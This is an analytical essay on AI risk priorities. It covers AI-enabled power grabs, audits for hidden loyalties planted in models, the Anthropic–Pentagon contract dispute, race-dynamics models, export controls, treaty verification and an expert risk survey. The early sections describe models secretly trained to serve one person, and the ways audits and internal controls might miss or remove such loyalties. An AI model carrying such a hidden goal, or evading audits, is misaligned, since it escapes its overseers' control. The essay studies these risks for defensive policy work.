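Gradual erosion of democracy could begin earliest. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively, or replace the officials who might refuse to take part. Forethought's analysis is mainly about AI that outperforms top human experts, but weaker systems could do some of this work because much of it is routine.

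### Why the deadline comes before the takeover

People have often recovered from bad governments by striking, rebelling or waiting for a dictator to die. If AI did the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose most of their effect, and AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. Prevention therefore matters more for concentrated control of AI than for harms that people can repair.

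The chance to prevent a takeover may also disappear before the takeover happens, because a leader who is gaining power can cancel audits or dismiss the people who run them. Forethought gives several reasons why some safeguards would survive. Other powerful people may defend the safeguards that protect them, and a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Many people might seize power only if they had an easy chance, so even a removable safeguard could prevent attempts by denying them that chance. This last argument applies to opportunists, but much less to someone who has been planning for years.

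Safeguards against hidden loyalties need to be ready by the time AI takes over AI research (2027 in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, around 2032 in Thomas Kwa's), because few people may then see how a company builds its models. Safeguards against misuse of autonomous weapons can come somewhat later, as long as they are ready before armies deploy the weapons widely.

A sudden seizure of power leaves no time to respond, but it has visible preconditions. A legislature could, for instance, forbid the wide use of autonomous weapons until the rules of command are in place. Gradual drift offers no obvious moment to act. Suppose AI companies pay 5% of a government's revenue, the share doubles every two years, and the government stops listening to voters once it reaches 40%, which takes six years. If a remedy takes three years to pass and implement, work on it has to start when the share is about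 14%, and few voters would be alarmed by then. Agreeing in advance on what to measure and what level should trigger action would help more against drift than an emergency plan.

### Audits, internal security and rules

Companies and governments have tried few of the remedies at scale, so any estimate of their lead times is rough.

To find hidden loyalties, auditors would test a model in a wide range of situations, examine its internal workings and search its training data for anything that could have taught it to serve one person. Ideally they would also see the training code and its full change history. The hidden goals that researchers have trained into models so far were basic and easy to find. A developer far ahead of its competitors could hide a loyalty much better, and outside auditors might have neither the access nor the AI tools to detect it.

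Auditors could start on today's models within months. A visit might last about as long as METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic. Reliable methods for auditing much stronger models could take years of research, and nobody knows whether they will exist by 2027.

Internal security makes tampering harder. A company can split development between teams and require several people to review each piece of code. It can also record a digital fingerprint of a model when training ends, store copies in several places and check later that nobody has altered the weights. Fingerprinting is cheap and could start within weeks, but it can't detect a loyalty inserted during training. It is harder to make these controls bind senior executives, who can usually override them. Staff also routinely retrain models for legitimate research, and any retraining could remove a model's safeguards.

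Rules can require AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI, and report requests for help with a coup. Forethought suggests that no single person should command enough of a military's autonomous weapons to take over. Large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials, and each weapon could have a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Buying from several suppliers also helps, unless they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

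A company can change the instructions for its own models within weeks. Laws usually take much longer to pass, but they are harder to remove. Neither approach settles what a military AI should do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities give opposite orders and both claim theirs are legal. The AI would be useless in a war if it refused orders too readily, but it would offer little protection against a coup if it accepted its commander's view of the law.

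### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over military contracts tested how well a company's rules restrain a government. Anthropic prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Several other agencies, some of them civilian, stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

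The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged both designations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports a split result. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

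Each side can accuse the other of holding too much power. The government argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time" because of its views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported, and nobody elected the company to decide which operations go ahead. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The two uses Anthropic prohibited are among the most useful to a leader staging a coup or suppressing opposition. Giving the state more control over AI companies makes a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier, a trade-off Hadshar had already described.

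Forethought had hoped that contracts would be durable safeguards because a government can't rewrite them on its own. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic change its terms, but it could exclude the company, so such terms restrain a government only while it has no equally good supplier with looser ones. If several leading developers insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would face a much harder choice. It did still want Anthropic's technology, and in May, while defending the designation, the administration was looking for ways to use the company's strongest model, Mythos, against cyber threats.

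Courts were a slow check. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell on September 2, about three weeks before the court ruled. Two of the judges had questioned whether they could second-guess the secretary at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

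This was a procurement dispute, and neither side was trying to seize control of the government. It is better evidence about how long contract terms and lawsuits take to work than about how likely a coup is.

### Wider access and more competitors

Giving more people access to strong AI makes it harder for one group to get far ahead. Forethought would give different groups access to different capabilities. The public could use most strategic and general reasoning abilities. Strong hacking tools would go first to the people who defend critical systems, and tools for AI research to employees and auditors. Weapons design would stay restricted, with several government bodies supervising it. Companies already sell access to their models, so extending it to auditors or legislators could take only weeks or months once the companies agreed.

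Open-weight models spread capabilities further, but users can remove their safeguards, including those meant to prevent help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Running the models also takes chips, and a few companies own most of them. A downloaded copy of last spring's best model would help a newspaper or a small country understand what a government was doing, but it might not help much against a group with a newer model and a million chips.

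Competition regulators could keep AI development as spread out as it is now by blocking mergers between developers. Forethought also advises against merging American AI development into a single national project unless other risks require it. Nobody outside such a project would understand its technology well enough to audit it, and the project's own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. Every ministry and military unit would also depend on one supplier. If a government does centralise development, Forethought recommends that the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several companies sell access to its models. Hadshar suggests building data centres in other democracies, but this is likely to take years, whereas blocking a merger can take months.

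Competition gives AI developers a reason to neglect safety. A single developer would be under less pressure to hurry and could guard dangerous capabilities more easily, but the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless first. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentration would reduce other AI risks overall. Audits avoid much of this dilemma because they can detect hidden goals, whether someone planted them or they arose by accident.

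### Would power stay distributed anyway?

Power may remain widely spread even without special effort. AI might be less useful for persuasion or research than people fear, or the self-improvement loop might be too weak to give anyone a lasting lead. The people who hold power today, including voters, will resist newcomers if they can see what is happening, and AI could help them see it. Anyone planning a coup would also have to worry that the AI might turn on them.

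Measures of concentration support this view for now. Five American developers have comparable resources, and open models are only months behind. These facts are less useful for predicting what happens after AI research is automated, when a short lead could grow quickly. Competition between companies also wouldn't necessarily stop a head of state from misusing AI, even if ten companies supplied it.

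People who think the danger is real still have reasons to hesitate about working on it. In September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant programme on the subject. It was worth $4 million, about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in an hour. With so little funding, the field has probably missed good opportunities, but the shortage also helps explain why it lacks a track record.

Some efforts to prevent a power grab could make one more likely. A detailed account of how to seize power could give someone the idea, and loud warnings could lead rivals to grab power before somebody else does. Hadshar considers work on audits and transparency safer than work on detailed plans of attack because it is harder to misuse. She advises most people to keep the risk in mind in their existing jobs, and encourages only well-placed people to work on it directly.

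## Can rivalry between great powers be eased in time?

Officials in Washington and Beijing may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still hurry to build it, because they think it would be worse if the other country built it first. Both countries might be safer if both slowed down, but neither can be sure that the other would.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem with some simple mathematics. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

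A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower can win with a safety just under 0.4, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions and wins. The leader has to go down to 0.4 to prevent this. The follower would then need a safety below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by cutting corners. In general:

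leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

This race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster, although both teams act rationally and neither wants one.

The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. The figures below are for µ = 1, where dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible difference in capability.

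| Capabilities the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is least likely when teams don't know how their skills compare, because weak or closely matched teams then don't know that they would have to gamble to win. The risk also falls when skill counts for more. Doubling µ, which measures how much skill counts, lowers the risk for two fully hostile, fully informed teams from 67% to 42%.

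Rivalry between the US and China differs from the model in ways that affect the remedies. Companies within each country also compete with one another, so an agreement between the two governments would have to bind the companies too. In the model, the loser accepts the result, but a real government can buy, copy or steal capability, attack a rival that is about to win, or negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would allow, but don't model such agreements.

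In the model, teams are always safest when they know nothing, but a treaty is hardly possible unless each side can see some of what the other is doing. Inspectors could partly avoid this conflict by checking how many chips a country uses without learning how good its AI models are.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous it is to skip precautions, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable.

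In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A game between two volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a wide lead could make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless.

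### How far apart the two countries are

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the US. Its capability index puts Chinese models seven months behind on average, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lag could reach nine months.

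Other measures made the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. These figures don't necessarily contradict a lag of seven or eight months, because a few percent can represent months of work, especially on tests where the best models all score close to the maximum.

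By late 2026 the American lead looked large again. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), notes that the firm added real software engineering, scientific work and harder reasoning to its test in late October. Kimi had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it better reflects long, independent work. If so, older tests may have understated the American lead.

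Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, but they can also rent chips abroad, so they may use a larger share than they own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

Rivals are already under pressure to hurry, but the harm this does depends partly on how soon they think decisive AI will arrive. A seven-month gap between them matters a great deal if such AI is one year away, but little if it is ten years away, because the order could change many times before then. In August, two of the three forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' update gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to automate coding by January 2027, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier.

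Self-improvement could also widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. If automation made American research five times as fast, American developers would make 35 months of progress at the old pace in the seven months Chinese developers needed to reach the point where that speedup began. China would have the most to fear just before the speedup, so it would probably be most tempted to cut corners or attack then. A remedy that takes effect only after AI research is automated could therefore miss the most dangerous period.

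### Export controls, now and in 2035

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments, so they fall further behind. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. A government can issue new controls within months, but the controls take longer to affect AI models because companies keep using the chips they already have.

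Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but they were still catching up for much of the time since 2022. The renewed American lead in late 2026 might mean that export controls have begun to work. Ahmed also mentions another possible explanation, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Export controls can also disrupt the country that imposes them. Fortune (2026) reported that they made two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for several weeks.

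The main objection to export controls on chips concerns timing. Chinese companies that can't buy the best foreign chips have a strong reason to make their own. Ord wrote for Forethought that by 2035 they will have had 13 years to get good at making them, and China may be ahead. The White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was thinking about shorter timelines. Ord adds that China may have invaded Taiwan by then, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

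The policy's value therefore depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose the controls do good if it arrives before 2035 and an equal amount of harm if it arrives later. They then do more harm than good on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, but much more good than harm on the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027. Someone who puts the chance of arrival before 2035 at 40% should support the controls only if the early benefit is more than 1.5 times the later harm.

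The later harm may be smaller than this suggests. China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls may have brought it forward by only a few years.

The early benefit is uncertain too, because controls can increase enmity as well as the leader's advantage. In the race model, if controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. A lead also reduces risk only if the leader uses it to proceed more cautiously, so a seven-month American lead adds no safety if American companies use it to compete with one another.

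### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI, it will sabotage the project. It could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack the power supply of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither gains by trying to dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes the situation among the leading AI powers.

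Deterrence is appealing mainly because it could be put in place quickly. The US and China already have skilled hackers and long-range missiles, so they would need no treaty or new technology, but they would still have to make clear to each other what would provoke an attack.

The closest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the US and Israel. It destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. Sabotaging an AI project might also delay it only temporarily. A country seven months behind would have to delay the leader by at least seven months to catch up, and might then have to sabotage the project again.

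A government planning sabotage also has to recognise when to act. In nuclear deterrence, the trigger for a response is mostly a missile launch, which satellites can see. An AI project could cross a dangerous threshold through a better algorithm known to a few dozen people, with no visible change in its buildings. A government that waits for clear evidence may therefore act too late, while acting on suspicion may start a war between nuclear powers over a project that was years from success.

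A data centre secure enough to keep out the most capable state agencies protects its model weights from theft, but it also blocks the quieter forms of sabotage, leaving a rival with mainly violent ones. Governments that rely on the threat of sabotage for deterrence might therefore want their rival's data centres to stay somewhat vulnerable, which conflicts with almost everything security engineers recommend.

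### Slowing down alone

A government could also slow its own developers without waiting for anyone. It could begin as soon as it had the legal power, so the lead time is short. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely, that people may overestimate the rewards, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

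The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a government values winning outright at 100, sharing the lead safely at 60, and disaster at 0. If its rival slows down, racing is the better choice only if the risk of disaster is below 40%. The government will therefore race if it thinks the risk is 10%, but hold back if it thinks the risk is 50%.

If the rival is already racing, however, a government that holds back may end up in second place and still suffer the disaster. So two governments may keep racing even if both think it is too dangerous, each waiting for proof that the other has slowed down. Evidence of danger could make them want an agreement, but each would still need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

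Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem among companies. In the model, three companies race from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interest extends this to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway, which helps, but much less than the common rule does.

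Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions rather than findings. States also differ from companies, since a government might respond to a rival's restraint by trying to overtake it.

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. A company that delays its own training, as Anthropic has done, faces the same difficulty.

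### The letter from AI company employees

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way out of the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among them that the pace of development might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive.

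The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down. They say the tools don't exist today, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. This can help when each company would slow down if it expected the others to.

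The letter calls for starting work that has a long lead time before anyone has agreed to use the result, which makes sense if the work on verification is slow. Its weakness is that it addresses only one of the two governments that would have to cooperate. Fortune noted in its report on the letter that many people believe any pause would give China an advantage. A pause that both countries could verify would address much of that worry, but a pause by the United States alone would not.

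### What a treaty would have to check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can continue safely. People could keep using AI applications that are already safe. Because the two countries don't trust each other, verification is a key part of the proposal.

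Computing power is the easiest thing to verify, because advanced chips are physical objects and only a handful of companies make the equipment to produce them. Governments could register chips when factories sell them and send inspectors to data centres. New chips could also report their location and stop working if someone blocked the signal.

Hidden chips are a serious problem for a treaty. OpenAI's 1.74 million chips made up about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so China's share of just over 5% was equivalent to about 600,000 to 900,000 chips. A government that hid a tenth of them would have at least 60,000. If software became twice as efficient every year, after four years those chips could do as much as 960,000 could at the start, more than half of what OpenAI was using. A treaty would therefore have to tighten its limits over time, and inspectors would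 have to start counting chips before large numbers were hidden.

Ord thinks Washington and Beijing could one day agree to forgo superintelligence, though a quick deal on self-improving AI might be harder to reach. If progress is gradual, he says, leaders will see what existing systems can do, and self-preservation may persuade them to agree once they believe their own families and countries are in danger. He says sceptics assume the danger will remain abstract. He also thinks trying to win the race and then disarm the loser is a poor strategy, because if the US came close to technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to strike first.

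Ord complains that many people dismiss verification after thinking about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the US cut up bombers and left the pieces in the open, where the other side could photograph them from above. He suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way. He accepts that years of work on verification might not produce a good method, but thinks it is much too early to assume so.

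Sceptics can reply that an algorithm, unlike a dismantled bomber, remains useful wherever someone keeps a copy. Each side might also sign a treaty to slow the other while continuing its own work in secret. And leaders may never get the gradual warning that Ord's argument relies on. He himself worries that self-improvement could squeeze five years of progress into one and skip the smaller accidents that would otherwise alarm people. His case for a treaty is strongest if AI develops slowly, and much weaker if AI research becomes automated in 2027.

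### How long nuclear inspections took

The US and China have made a start. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

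Nuclear arms control also produced a crisis line long before it produced inspections.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The US proposes international control of atomic energy, with inspections | June 1946 |
| Washington and Moscow open a hotline | August 1963 |
| The two sides first limit their long-range missiles, relying on satellites to check | May 1972 |
| President Reagan proposes abolishing medium-range land-based missiles | November 1981 |
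| Both sides sign a treaty to do so | December 1987 |
| Inspectors begin visiting each other's missile sites | July 1988 |

Missile inspections began 42 years after the first proposal, and six years and eight months after Reagan's. If an AI agreement took as long as the shorter period, starting in September 2026, inspections would begin in May 2033. That is probably early enough on Ord's forecast, but about six years too late if AI research is automated in 2027.

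Negotiators could reach an AI agreement faster than they reached the nuclear treaties, because they can learn from those treaties and a few companies already know where most of the AI chips went. A serious AI accident might also speed up negotiations, as the Cuban missile crisis did when it frightened both governments into arranging the hotline between Washington and Moscow in less than a year. But unlike missiles, the chips that train dangerous models also have civilian uses, and the businesses that rely on them will resist both limits and inspections.

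Some of the slowest work doesn't depend on a treaty. Companies can design chips that report their location, and governments can start a register of the largest data centres. If the world's computing power doubles every year, chips made before a new design arrives will provide only a quarter of it two years later. Each year of delay doubles the number of older chips that inspectors would have to find by other means.

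## How do experts rank these risks, and what do their numbers measure?

People who want to compare AI risks often ask experts, because nobody can work out how likely an AI catastrophe is by counting past ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest attempts, which collected the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The experts rated rivalry, concentrated power and AI-enabled attacks among the most severe. Nobody asked them how much each risk would fall with extra work, so their answers are weaker evidence about tractability than about severity.

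### How the panel reached its answers

The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. This clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question, and anonymity keeps famous participants from swaying the rest. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other people's written comments, and AI-generated summaries.

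Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had its own panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

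Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or reached a comparable level in one of eight other areas, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. US regulators often value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so $100 billion is equivalent to at most 10,000 deaths. Some of the panel's probability of catastrophe may therefore come from events much less serious than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

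The scale also has no level above catastrophic, so a million deaths, human extinction and a permanent dictatorship all get the same score. This makes power concentration especially hard to judge, because its worst outcomes could be permanent. Saeri and colleagues concede that a lasting dictatorship might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

### Where the four risks appear

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Their categories don't exactly match the four sources of risk, but these are the closest.

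| Category in the study | What it covers | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Self-improvement, among much else | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Attacks that use AI, including on ordinary software | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
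| Competitive dynamics | Races between companies or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

Self-improvement falls under dangerous capabilities, a category whose definition lists "AI development" as one of eight examples, alongside deception, hacking and weapons design. An expert could have given dangerous capabilities 20% while thinking mainly about biological weapons, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% comes from self-improvement.

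The security gap falls under several of the study's categories. Using AI to exploit a flaw in PHP belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, and stealing a model's weights belongs under AI security vulnerabilities. The break-in at Hugging Face could count under dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals or harm from many AI systems interacting.

AI security vulnerabilities were not among the five most severe risks. With mitigation, their chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%. Their chance under business as usual was probably below about 18%, because they were not among the risks that mitigation reduced most, by eight to ten percentage points.

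The categories for power and competition are also broad. Power centralisation covers both a faction seizing a government and a few companies keeping most of the profits from AI. Competitive dynamics includes OpenAI racing Anthropic as well as the US racing China, so the 16.6% doesn't measure the danger of great-power competition alone.

The intervals in the table overlap so much that the order of the four risks could easily be due to chance. They show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. They also suggest that the experts disagreed strongly. About 80 people rated power centralisation, and the width of the interval suggests that their answers had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points. For example, if 60 experts had said 3% and 20 had said 63%, the average would have been 18%, even though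 nobody would have given a figure close to 18%.

### Why the severity ranking looks different

Ranked by average severity, competitive dynamics moves up from fourth place to a tie for first. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows how to calculate this average. Suppose experts give a risk a 20% chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30% of minor harm, 30% of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophic harm (level 5). The average is:

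0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49. Power centralisation averaged 3.47, and false information came fifth with 3.44. These differences are too small to guide funding decisions.

The calculation also treats every step on the scale as an equal increase in harm, but the actual increases are unequal. Substantial harm means up to 99 deaths, severe harm up to a million, and catastrophic harm more than a million. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm averages 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm, although the second could kill millions. For people mainly concerned with catastrophes, the probabilities in the table are therefore a better guide than average severity.

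### Does a bigger fall mean a more tractable risk?

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers rank the risks by how much mitigation reduces their average severity. That ranking does not necessarily measure tractability, and neither do the falls in the chance of catastrophe. In percentage points, that chance fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten points each.

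Saeri and colleagues warn that higher risks have more room to fall. If mitigation halved every risk, a 20% risk would fall by ten percentage points and a 10% risk by five. Dividing each fall by the starting figure largely corrects for this. Measured this way, the risks from dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation fall by 39% to 44%, and the risk from competition falls by 58%.

That doesn't necessarily make competition the most tractable risk. The mitigation scenario assumes that governments and organisations make an effort, but getting them to do so is most of the problem with competition. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions for fear that a rival will win. An expert who answers the question as written can assume that this obstacle is already gone. The assumption matters less for cyberattacks, because a software company can fix its own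 flaws without waiting for competitors.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that enough people will make the effort needed against weapons and cyberattacks, but only a 20% chance that enough rivals will make the effort needed to ease competition. The expected fall is then 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks, and 9.6 × 0.2 = 1.9 points for competition. These probabilities are invented, but they show how easily the order could reverse.

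The scenario also specifies no budget, whereas tractability is about how much progress a given increase in resources would produce. A risk that $1 billion would cut by 39% could be more tractable than one that $100 billion would cut by 58%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description vague because naming a figure, such as a share of national income, might have swayed the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One could have pictured a few company audits and another an international treaty.

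The experts expected mitigation to reduce every risk by a similar amount. Their average severity ratings fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, for problems as different as offensive content and biological weapons. Perhaps tractability varies little, as Thomas Kwa argued on other grounds. It seems at least as likely that experts who had no particular policy in mind lowered every rating by roughly the same amount.

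Remedies with long lead times also get little credit, because the study's time frame ends in 2030. If inspections of AI chips took as long to arrange as the missile inspections that followed Reagan's proposal, they would begin in 2033. An expert could therefore leave them out of the answer even while believing they are the best available remedy for great-power competition.

The experts' written comments are better evidence about tractability than the falls are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it. This is consistent with its proportional fall, which was the smallest of the four. The expert's argument is a reason to expect technical fixes to be insufficient, but it is little help in judging whether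 antitrust law or limits on military AI would work.

### What worries the experts most

At the end, all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. If they had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. The risk chosen most often appeared on about twice as many lists.

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
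|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics tied for first on severity but isn't in this top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

The two rankings come from different people, since only specialists rated a risk's severity but everyone could name it as a concern, including those who knew it mainly from the news. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be especially noticeable to experts from other fields, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture well. Growing emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

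Competition may also have received fewer votes because it is a risk factor. Someone who fears that a race will lead to an AI-designed virus can choose weapons, competition or both, and may well prefer weapons because they would cause the deaths directly. The rankings also depend on how the list divides up a problem. Three of its categories concern falsehood and propaganda. Two are in the top five for concern, and the third, false information, is in the top five for severity. A single category covering all three might have ranked first for concern.

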